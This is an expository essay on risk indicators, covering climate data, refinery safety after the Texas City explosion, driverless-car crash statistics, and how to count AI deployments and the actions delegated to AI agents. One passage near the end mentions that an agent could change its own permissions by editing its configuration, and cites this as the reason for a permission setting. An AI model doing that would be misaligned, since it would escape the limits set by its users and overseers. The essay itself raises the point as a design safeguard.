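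Aerosols also make recent temperatures harder to interpret. A limit on sulphur in ship fuel cut ships' sulphur dioxide emissions from 10.4 million tonnes in 2019 to 2.0 million in 2020, and other countries and industries have also cut their aerosol pollution. Forster and colleagues regard the loss of cooling from these aerosols as the main reason that human-caused warming has accelerated since the 2000s. Over the past decade, growth in carbon dioxide emissions slowed to 0.3% a year, from 1.7% in the decade before, according to the Global Carbon Project. Someone who watched only temperature might conclude that emissions were growing faster than ever, while someone who watched only the growth rate of emissions might think the danger was easing, although emissions were at a record high.

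Temperatures over the next two years could also be misleading. A powerful El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, developed in 2026. It will probably push temperatures above the human-caused level for a while, as the last one did in 2023 and 2024. A cooler year afterwards won't mean that warming has stopped.

### Warming from past emissions and from future ones

This year's temperature is largely the result of earlier emissions. How much more warming those emissions will bring depends on what "stopping" emissions means.

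If carbon dioxide stayed permanently at its projected 2026 level, 54% above the pre-industrial level, the planet would keep warming as the ocean slowly heated up. With a sensitivity of 3 °C, the formula above gives eventual warming of 3 × log₂(1.54), or about 1.9 °C above the pre-industrial temperature, from carbon dioxide alone. But people would have to keep emitting carbon dioxide to hold the concentration steady, because oceans and plants absorb it.

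If people stopped emitting carbon dioxide altogether, the concentration would fall. The cooling effect of that fall would roughly offset the delayed warming of the ocean, so the best estimate is that temperature would stay about level, though it could drift either way. Most future warming from carbon dioxide therefore depends on future emissions. (A halt to all fuel burning would also remove the aerosols within weeks, which would add some warming quickly.)

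That is why scientists can calculate a remaining carbon budget, the amount people can still emit before reaching a given temperature. Forster and colleagues start from average human-caused warming of 1.24 °C in 2016–25 and set aside 0.10 °C for future warming from other gases and aerosols. A limit of 1.5 °C then leaves 0.16 °C for carbon dioxide, or about 360 billion tonnes counted from the middle of that decade. People had emitted 213 billion of those by the end of 2025, and thawing permafrost and similar effects take up another 7 billion. After rounding, the published budget is 130 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, a little over three years of emissions at the 2025 rate. (The Global Carbon Project's estimate, from November 2026, is 150 billion.)

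The remaining carbon budget ranges from 10 billion tonnes for a 90% chance of staying below 1.5 °C to 480 billion for a 10% chance. A simple extrapolation of human-caused warming reaches 1.5 °C around 2030, slightly later than the central budget estimate implies. Temperature and emissions therefore now give similar warnings, but the budget has an advantage for policy because governments can use it to estimate how much a given cut would achieve.

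### Does physics make this input more trustworthy?

Emissions are a more trustworthy input indicator than credit growth or antibiotic use, at least for temperature. A tonne of carbon dioxide has almost the same effect on the climate wherever people emit it, while the effect of a dose of antibiotics can vary greatly between hospitals. Physicists can measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, without relying on the climate record, whereas the case against fast credit growth rests mostly on the record of past crises. Banks and bacteria can also change their behaviour in response to policy, while the physical properties of carbon dioxide stay the same.

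The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air also provides a check between emissions and temperature. If oceans and plants began to absorb much less than half of what people emit, scientists would see the effect on the concentration long before they saw it in global temperature.

There is only one atmosphere, though, so this confidence cannot come from a track record. The case depends on the theory being right, and scientists have been wrong about important links in it before, as Revelle and Suess were about the ocean.

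Physics also can't predict how much fuel people will burn. Callendar assumed constant emissions and so expected carbon dioxide to rise far more slowly than it did. Four decades later, Barbat (1979) wrote in *CO2 Newsletter, Vol. 1, no. 2* that carbon dioxide would double by around 2030 if fossil emissions kept growing by 4% a year. That rate would have multiplied emissions sixfold by 2025, but they only about doubled. Emissions depend on economies, technology and politics, so there is little reason to trust a forecast of them more than a forecast of lending.

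The well-tested part of the theory links emissions to temperature, but people mostly care about the effects of warming. How much damage 1.5 °C of warming does depends on where people live, what they grow and how well they have prepared, none of which can be worked out from total emissions.

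## What can be counted when the disaster itself is rare?

When disasters are rare, people can count smaller failures that share some of their causes, such as gas leaks that don't ignite. These precursors are often frequent enough to show whether a plant is getting safer, but the evidence that they predict major accidents is weak. People can also measure how long a system has run without a disaster, though a clean record has to be very long before it is good evidence that the system is safe.

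### The Texas City explosion

In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 170.

The refinery had been doing very well on its injury rate, the safety measure that counted towards bonuses. Hopkins reports in *Thinking about process safety indicators* that this rate was a third of the industry average, and that it improved so much in 2004 that BP gave the whole workforce an extra payment. Three people died at the site that year, but the official injury rate excludes deaths. Meanwhile, spills and other escapes of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP counted these too, but neither workers' nor managers' bonuses depended on them.

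After the explosion, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, warned that a period without an accident does not necessarily show that all is well. It also criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators, which reveal a problem only after something has gone wrong.

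Hopkins, a sociologist, thinks that which hazard an indicator measures matters more than whether it is leading or lagging. Most injuries at a refinery come from falls, trips and vehicle accidents, which have little to do with whether the plant will explode. BP's injury rate measured the wrong hazard, and a leading indicator of the same hazard, such as the number of ladders inspected, would have been no better. Hopkins notes that nobody in the airline industry would judge the risk of a crash by how often staff get hurt at work. The Longford gas plant in Australia also had an excellent injury record before it exploded.

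The Baker panel's own findings support him. CBS News quotes the panel's conclusion that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, meaning control over the dangerous materials in the plant. The most important new measure the panel recommended was a lagging one, a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and injuries caused by the process.

Both BP and OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, relied on the wrong measure. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), which investigates industrial accidents, found failings at every level of BP. According to EHS Today's *CSB* (2007), the board also criticised OSHA for concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. That policy made a refinery with few injuries a low priority, even if it leaked often.

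### Activity, failed tests and failures in use

Hopkins found three types of measure in a 2006 guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Type A measures safety activity, such as the share of alarm tests that staff carry out on schedule. Type B counts failures that those tests reveal, and type C counts failures in normal use, such as an alarm that stays silent when a tank overfills.

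The guide classified these types in three incompatible ways:

| Type | By the formal definition | In most of the examples | As input or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Safety activity | Not covered | Leading | Leading |
| B. Failures found in tests | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| C. Failures in use | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

Type B is the hardest to classify as leading or lagging. A failed alarm test seems to be a leading indicator because it comes before any accident, but it also shows that the plant has been running with a broken alarm, which is an outcome of poor maintenance.

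Calling both A and B "leading" hides an important difference. Suppose one plant tests 98 of its 100 alarms on time and 20 of them don't work. Another plant tests only 60 on time, and all 60 work. The first plant scores much better on type A, even though its alarms are very probably much worse.

Type A is also the easiest to improve without making anyone safer. A manager whose bonus depends on how many people complete a course can shorten the course, perhaps in good conscience, whereas hiding a broken alarm requires lying. *The Use of Process Safety Performance Indicators* (Travers, Beckett and Carter, 2008), written by three HSE officials, suggests starting with the share of staff trained and later replacing it with the share who can do the task safely when observed.

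Hopkins prefers to count failures in use (type C), because a failure in use has already brought the plant closer to a disaster. He would use types A and B only when failures in use are too rare to count. Failures in use still need careful definition. The Baker panel's count of fires, for example, included a shorted 120-volt switch but left out a fire in an office rubbish bin.

### Events frequent enough to yield a rate

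Hopkins concludes that a measure of how well an organisation manages safety needs to count events frequent enough to yield a rate, and that the distinction between leading and lagging indicators is largely irrelevant for this purpose.

Spills at the Texas City refinery were frequent enough to distinguish a change in their yearly count from chance. If spills happen independently of one another, chance alone would rarely make two yearly counts of around 500 differ by more than about 60. The count rose by 208, so either the refinery was getting worse or its staff had become much better at reporting spills.

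Explosions at a single refinery are too rare to be a useful measure of its risk. Suppose there are 150 refineries and each has a 1% chance of a fatal explosion in any year. A given refinery then has a 90% chance of getting through a decade without one. If its risk doubles to 2%, it still has an 82% chance, so a decade without an explosion is weak evidence that its risk is the lower of the two. Across the whole industry, though, we would expect 15 explosions in a decade at the lower risk and 30 at the higher, a difference a regulator could detect.

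A death rate can be a good indicator for an industry, and perhaps for a very large company, but meaningless for one site. Hopkins calls this a zoom effect. The industry's rate does not show which refinery is about to explode, so a site manager has to count something more common, such as leaks.

Where deaths are frequent, the death rate is a better measure of safety than inputs such as audits. When Hopkins was writing, well over 10,000 people a year died in Chinese coal mines. He argues that if mine owners had doubled their safety audits and the death rate had stayed the same, nobody should have concluded that the mines were safer.

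Some of the most important warnings are too rare to track by counting, but they still deserve investigation. Before the Longford explosion, for example, part of the plant became abnormally cold, and managers failed to treat this as a warning.

### Are near misses leading or lagging?

Safety engineers disagree about whether near misses are leading or lagging indicators. Many treat them as leading because they come before a major accident. Travers (2016), who helped write the HSE guide, says in *Why a near-miss is never a leading indicator!* that they are always lagging. He worries that companies dismiss near misses as lucky escapes when each is an "adverse system outcome", evidence that a safeguard has already failed.

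His example is a tank with a high-level alarm. Operators should stop filling at a set level below the alarm. If the liquid rises past that level, the ordinary controls have failed, even if it never reaches the alarm. Counting such events lets the operators fix the problem before the alarm fails too. Travers and his HSE colleagues had already recommended in 2008 that companies set lagging indicators at the earliest detectable deviation, to give warning before anything leaks.

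A widely used industry scheme avoids choosing. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), from an American organisation of chemical engineers and companies, ranks events in four tiers:

| Tier | What companies count |
|---|---|
| 1 | Serious events, such as a release that kills someone or a fire that costs at least $100,000 |
| 2 | Lesser events, such as a fire that costs between $2,500 and $100,000 |
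| 3 | Near misses and other occasions when a safeguard had to act |
| 4 | How well people carry out safety work, judged by audits and observation |

Tier 1 indicators are lagging and Tier 4 indicators are leading. CCPS classes near misses as lagging or leading, depending on whether they come from an actual incident or from a routine check. It draws no fixed line between Tiers 3 and 4.

As with loan defaults, whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on which event is meant, and Travers and colleagues sensibly advise companies not to spend much time on the distinction.

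### Do small failures predict large ones?

Mazri (2024), in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*, examined more than 20 contributions to the debate about these indicators and concluded that nobody has proved a relationship between lower-tier and top-tier events in process safety. Ranking events in tiers nonetheless suggests that a plant with many events in the lower tiers will eventually have one at the top. This idea comes from studies of ordinary workplace injuries, which looked for a fixed ratio between near misses or dangerous behaviour and serious injuries. Leaks and explosions may not follow such a ratio, because whether a leak becomes a disaster depends on how several failures combine.

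The other evidence is no stronger. Hopkins cites research that found warning signs before virtually every major accident. That is a hit rate of nearly 100%, but researchers who start from accidents can't calculate a false alarm rate, because they don't study the plants where similar signs appeared and no accident followed. Spills at Texas City rose by 52% before the explosion, but that one case doesn't show how many refineries had a similar rise and no explosion. Travers and colleagues reported very positive feedback from companies that had adopted indicators, largely because choosing them had exposed weak points in the plant. This benefit doesn't show that the indicators predict accidents.

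Leaks may still be a useful warning, because even a strong link between leaks and major accidents would be hard to detect. Suppose researchers followed 500 plants for ten years, and each plant had on average a one-in-1,000 chance of a major accident in any year. They could expect five accidents. If half of the plants leaked a lot and were twice as likely to have a major accident as the others, the leaky half would average 3.3 accidents and the other half 1.7. Chance alone could easily produce a gap that large.

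Mazri suggests testing shorter links instead. Researchers could check whether plants that maintain their alarms on time have fewer alarm failures, since both happen often enough to count. This is practical, but it leaves out how one safeguard's failure affects another, which is often how disasters happen. For now, there is a good case for reducing leaks because each one is dangerous in itself, but a much weaker case for treating a low leak rate as evidence that an explosion is unlikely.

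### The rule of three

What if there is nothing to count, because no disaster has happened yet? A simple rule gives the highest risk that is reasonably compatible with a clean record. If the chance of disaster in one trial is *p*, the chance of none in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives, when *n* is large,

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

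The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the risk per trial at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without an event. If the true risk were any higher, the chance of seeing no events in those trials would have been less than 5%.

For a refinery that has run for 20 years without an explosion, the bound is 3/20, or 15% a year, so the record is compatible with an explosion about every seven years. The true risk is probably far lower, but showing that requires evidence beyond the 20 years without an explosion, so the Baker panel was right to warn against taking comfort from such a record.

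The rule also assumes that the risk stays constant. Pipes corrode and experienced workers retire, so a refinery's early safety record may not help much in estimating its risk next year.

### How many miles would prove a driverless car safe?

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, made this calculation for driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive

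3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years.

The required mileage is lowest if there are no deaths. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars are as dangerous as human drivers. If the cars are safer, it would take even more miles because deaths would accumulate more slowly.

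*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such models rely on the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. But Kalra and Paddock did not use that distribution to calculate the 275 million miles, and it is accurate enough for 96 deaths.

A more serious limitation is that the calculation ignores everything engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that researchers should ask how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have. Suppose that design reviews and tests make engineers 80% sure that a car will cause 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, and that they expect it to cause 2 if they are wrong. After 100 million miles without a death, Bayes's rule raises their confidence to 96%. That distance is little more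 than a third of the mileage in the RAND report, but the result depends heavily on whether the original 80% was justified.

Any very safe system needs an enormous amount of use to demonstrate its safety by use alone. Ladkin (2025) complains in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that RAND overlooked two aerospace papers on this problem from more than two decades earlier.

Driverless cars have reached the lower figure of 275 million miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million in July. At 4 million miles a week, it would take about another 41 years to reach 8.8 billion, though the fleet is growing. Kalra and Paddock had warned that test-driving could not supply this much evidence before companies released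 the cars, and most of the miles came from carrying paying passengers.

### What the crash rates show

For injuries, the evidence is already strong. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. Through June 2026, the number of vehicles in crashes per million miles was:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
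| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo made these comparisons itself, and they required some judgement. For example, about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raised the human rate for injuries to allow for them. Without that correction, the difference for injuries would still be about 74%.

An independent study found a similar pattern. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

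The IIHS study also shows that a count means little without exposure, the number of opportunities for harm. The researchers found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars. Neither company had published its mileage, so nobody could tell whether its cars crashed more or less often than human drivers. The reporting definition also made comparison harder, because companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. The researchers judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes they examined were serious enough for a human driver to have reported.

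The measure of exposure must also match the event being counted. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Police statistics usually count crashes, while a company counts its own crashed cars. In this example, comparing the two rates would make a driverless car look twice as dangerous as an identical human-driven one. Waymo avoids this by counting vehicles for both driverless and human-driven cars.

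Three of Waymo's cities had no crashes with serious injury or death, but the three zeros are not equally informative:

| City | Million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo lists all three as a 100% reduction. In Los Angeles, the upper bound from the rule of three is far below the human rate, so the cars are almost certainly safer there by this measure. In Atlanta, the bound is above the human rate, and average drivers would have had about a 15% chance of also recording zero events. A count of zero starts to be good evidence of a lower rate only when at least three events would have been expected at the human rate.

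### What about deaths?

Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths, and it does not publish deaths separately. Its figures imply three crashes with serious injury or death, compared with about 58 at the human rate. The upper bound on its rate of fatal crashes is 1.1 per 100 million miles if none of the three was fatal (3 per 271.3 million), and 2.9 if all three were. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate at 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022, and between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. Even if none of the three crashes was fatal, the record shows only that Waymo's cars are probably no deadlier than the average American driver.

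That national average is a poor benchmark. It includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The mileage total also combines many software versions. Waymo defends this as normal practice, and splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. But the rule of three assumes a constant risk, and a new version could be safer or less safe than the last.

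Inferring a fall in deaths from the fall in injuries relies on the same assumption that engineers make about leaks and explosions, but it is more plausible here. Fatal crashes often involve speeding, alcohol or distraction, which Waymo's software largely avoids, and the reduction is larger for serious crashes than for minor ones. In simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

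Injury crashes at junctions fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. Driverless cars could kill people in ways that human drivers don't. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks, and a single attack or faulty update might affect many cars at once. Millions of uneventful miles would give little warning of such a failure, because the rule of three treats each mile as an independent trial. It is reasonable to expect that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers on the same streets, but the mileage alone doesn't yet prove it.

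## What does counting AI deployments show?

A count of deployments shows how far AI has spread, and so how many people and organisations a fault could reach. It does not show what the systems have permission to do. The counts also depend heavily on method. In autumn 2026, one count put the share of American businesses using AI at 25% and another put it at 56%.

### From training runs to daily use

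Officials and researchers can count four things, listed here from the furthest upstream to the nearest to the user.

| Count | Who holds the data | When outsiders see them | What one unit means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer | When a law requires a report | One arithmetic operation during training |
| Models released | Anyone who reads announcements | The same day | One named model, however many people use it |
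| Users | Developers, statistical offices, payment companies | After two weeks to six months or more | A person or firm that used AI at least once in some period |
| Volume of use | Developers and cloud companies | When a company chooses to announce them | One token, which is a word or part of a word |

Training compute is the total arithmetic a developer's computers do to produce a model. A common approximation is

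training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer can work this out before training starts, months before anyone uses the model, so compute gives the longest lead time of the four.

### How the law uses compute

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the training in the example took. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the developer must then assess and reduce that risk, among other duties. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

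California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The heaviest duties fall on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue figure. Large developers must register with the state, and The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November 2026 that registration had opened. Officials can use the register to identify whom to ask, but it lists each developer once, regardless of how many users the developer has.

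The main argument for compute thresholds is that they are easy to apply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and estimates that there are one or two such runs a year, so most of the industry would have nothing to report. Compute is also known early, whereas dangerous abilities can't be tested until there is a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concedes that most risks vary continuously while a threshold is a sharp line. It regards a useful threshold as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure.

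The objection is that compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, and a worse one to the harm it will do. Drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to match a leading model's abilities while staying under a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model it has already trained, or let the finished model compute for longer on each question. SB 53 addresses some of this by counting the compute used for fine-tuning. No training threshold can cover the last method, because the extra computing happens after training, each time someone uses the model.

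The figures are also uncertain. Developers report their own compute, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no jurisdiction with an independent technical way to check those reports. It also notes that the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in about 20 months, and tenfold is the difference between the European and Californian thresholds. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional.

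*Beyond Training* concludes that compute thresholds are useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look, but don't govern what happens after training. That seems right, since a screening test can tolerate many errors if a better test follows. But compute is nearly useless as an ongoing measure of society's reliance on AI, because of two models with identical training, one may have ten users and the other a billion.

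### How many businesses use AI?

The best official series comes from the US Census Bureau, which sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. The Bureau asks each business whether it used AI in the previous two weeks, as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Results for the two weeks to 4 October 2026 came out on 22 October, 18 days later. That is very fast for official statistics. By comparison, Finland's figure for spring 2026 came out on 26 November.

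The American share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 and 25.0% by 1 November, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Earlier figures are harder to compare because the Census Bureau changed its question. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, points out that the share was 3.7% in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025, then jumped to about 18% when the bureau began asking about AI in any business function instead of only in producing goods or services. The new wording raised the share about as much as the next eleven months of growth did.

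The bureau changed the question again in October 2026, when an executive order required it to ask about "Super Intelligence" (the bureau added that this was formerly called AI). The share fell by 0.4 points and then recovered, so the new term doesn't seem to have confused many people.

Other counts give very different answers:

| Who counted | Share using AI | What counted as using it |
|---|---|---|
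| US Census Bureau | 25.0% (to 1 November 2026) | A business said it had used AI in the past two weeks |
| Statistics Finland | 55% (spring 2026) | An enterprise used AI technologies |
| Ramp | 55.9% (September 2026) | A US business in Ramp's data paid for an AI product that month |
| McKinsey | Nearly 90% (May–June 2026) | A respondent said their organisation used AI regularly |

The Finnish share had risen by 17 points in a year, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). The last two rows come from a comparison by the investor Nathan Benaich, whose *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) explains that Ramp's data cover only payments made through its own system, so they miss free tools, and that a payment doesn't prove anyone used the product. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents Ramp's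 figure as the share of "all businesses" that pay for AI, a much broader claim than the data support. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

A count of firms also gives a corner shop the same weight as a supermarket chain, even though large firms are more likely to use AI. About 40% of American firms with 250 or more employees use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of all firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that those firms had 32% of the employees. The share of employees is the better measure for a hazard that depends on how many people rely on AI.

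Unlike most input indicators, the Census survey also covers businesses' plans. Early forecasts were poor. TechInformed describes a US government paper in which businesses surveyed in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Later forecasts were better, and in late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months and just over 21% were. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that expectations between December 2025 and early May 2026 ranged from 20% to 23%, slightly below the 25% that had adopted AI by November. The survey's figure for current use is already prompt, and the data on plans therefore give up to six months' more notice.

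AI use has spread among firms, but so far few report that it has affected their employment or productivity. Tabarrok notes that in early 2024, when about 5% of businesses used AI, 94.6% of businesses said it had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. Two years later, when about 18% used it, 95.7% said so. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, but that executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. Both surveys predate most of the growth in 2026, and employment is only one possible outcome, but the results suggest that an adoption rate should not be read as a measure of impact.

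### How many people, and how much use?

Most figures on consumer use come from the companies themselves. OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion by early December, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion *monthly* users in October, up 350 million in a year, according to Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The two companies' figures can't be added together, because many people use both apps and someone who opens an app once a month counts in Google's monthly figure but in only about one of every four of OpenAI's weekly figures.

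AI agents can also spread quickly. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a personal agent that proactively helps people meet their goals. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada, nearly 3% of the two countries' population, set up accounts within a month and a half. An annual survey could have missed this growth. But an account is a weak unit for counting deployments, because a person who tried Muse once counts the same as a person who lets it handle their email.

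Volume of use corrects for some of this. Rijo reports that Google's models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for outside developers, up 40% in three months. At that rate, traffic would almost quadruple in a year. The number of people using the Gemini app grew by about half in the past year. The comparison is rough because these are different products, but it suggests that counting users can badly understate growth in use.

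### Two firms with one AI system each

Suppose one firm uses an AI system to draft letters, which a clerk reads and sends. Another firm uses one to pay invoices of up to $10,000 each without human approval. Each system handles 200 items a week.

| In one week | Letters | Invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 1 | 1 |
| Text written by the system | 80,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| Most it could pay out without approval | $0 | $2 million |

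Counting deployments scores the firms equally, and measuring the volume of text ranks them in the wrong order. Both firms would answer yes to the Census Bureau's question. If the first firm set its system to send the letters itself, or the second raised its limit to $50,000, none of the counts in this section would change. The total number of antibiotic doses has a similar weakness.

Far more companies seem to use AI at the moment than let it make decisions on its own. In a European survey of small and medium-sized companies, 42% used AI or automated management systems, but only 2% fully automated decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). The 2% could grow many times over while the 42% changed little. Records of which tools agents use come closer to measuring that growth than counts of deployments do.

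### Exposure and shared faults

A count of users provides the denominator for a harm rate. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by a third between February and early December 2026. If the number of harmful episodes had also grown by a third, the rate per user would not have changed. The count of Cruise's crashes had no such denominator.

Counts can also show dependence on a few models if they record which model each deployment uses. If 1,000 firms each have an AI system with a 1% chance a year of a serious fault, and the systems are all different and fail independently, about ten firms have a fault in a typical year. If all 1,000 use the same model and the fault lies in the model, the average is still ten a year, but on average 99 years in 100 have no faults and in the other year every firm has the same fault at once. Until that year, a count of harm would look better for the firms that share a model.

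A simple measure of this dependence is the sum of the squares of each model's share of deployments. It equals the chance that two deployments picked at random use the same model. The sum is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10 for ten equally popular models, and 0.52 when one model has 70% of deployments and three have 10% each.

Calculating it for the real economy would be difficult. In its main question, the Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, not whose AI they use, and a firm that buys products from five suppliers may be relying on a single model. Firms that share a model also may not share all its faults, because they give it different instructions and permissions. But when a single product has a billion users, a fault that affects one user in a thousand affects a million people.

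### Copies and internal systems that escape the count

Some developers publish their models' weights, the parameters needed to run a model, so anyone can download and change these open-weight models. Nobody has a complete record of the copies. One download may serve a whole company or sit unused on a laptop, and a payment index misses copies that people run on their own machines. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones and link them to many cases of misuse. So a count of the leading companies' customers may include most users of a new ability for less than a year, until uncounted open-weight copies have it too.

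The Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also highlights deployments inside AI companies. Developers first use their most capable models internally, without outside oversight, to build new models and check the safety of others. Counts of releases or customers exclude this internal use, although a fault in a model used this way could affect every later model.

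Its section on monitoring the AI "ecosystem" proposes research on ways to fill these gaps. Developers could use secure systems that let outside authorities see internal uses above a set threshold. Cloud companies and chip owners could help show who is using computing power and for what. Watermarks in a model's weights or text could help identify copies, and agents could carry IDs so others can trace their actions. Researchers could also collect more data on how people use models, if they can protect users' privacy.

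Casper and Mindermann admit that determined users can get around most of these methods, and that few organisations have fully adopted them. Monitoring cloud computing looks like the most promising way to count deployments, because many people who download a large open-weight model still have to rent the chips to run it. It would work much less well for models small enough to run on a laptop.

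## What does counting actions delegated to AI show?

A count of delegated actions shows what people let AI systems do, which a count of deployments leaves out. The published figures suggest that agents increasingly change things instead of only looking them up, that few of their actions are irreversible, and that most involve a person. But the best figures come from a single provider or from downloads of public software, and nobody seems to have tested whether they predict harm.

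### From a tool call to a delegated action

A language model by itself only produces text. To do anything else, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies the details, such as an address and a message for an email tool. A program connected to the model carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next tool call.

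Suppose someone asks an agent to move a meeting. The agent might make five tool calls: two to read calendars, one to work out when both people are free, one to change the booking and one to email the other person. Only the last two are delegated actions. If the agent had to read ten calendars before making the same change, it would make 13 calls but still take two actions, so a count of calls can grow without people delegating anything more.

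### What gives an action weight

Saving a draft and paying out $10,000 each count as one action. How much an action matters depends on the stakes, whether anyone can undo it, how much the agent can access, and whether a person approves it first.

People who work with agents already make these distinctions. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, participants let the agent retrieve files freely but wanted to confirm almost every email, because an email is both irreversible and visible to outsiders. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), 7 of 35 developers had added steps where a user must confirm or revise what the agent does, and some had made its actions reversible.

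Breadth of access matters because a small action can make larger ones possible. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help scientists run computing jobs. In the system's middle setting, an agent can read logs and edit the user's project files without asking, but it needs permission to change files elsewhere. One reason is that an agent could change its own permissions by editing its configuration.

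A weighted count takes account of these differences. Here is an invented week at one firm:

| Action | Number | Loss if wrong | Share nobody could undo | Share nobody checks | Unprotected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | 10,000 | $20 | 5% | 90% | $9,000 |
| Email a customer | 500 | $200 | 100% | 50% | $50,000 |
| Pay an invoice | 50 | $5,000 | 60% | 80% | $120,000 |

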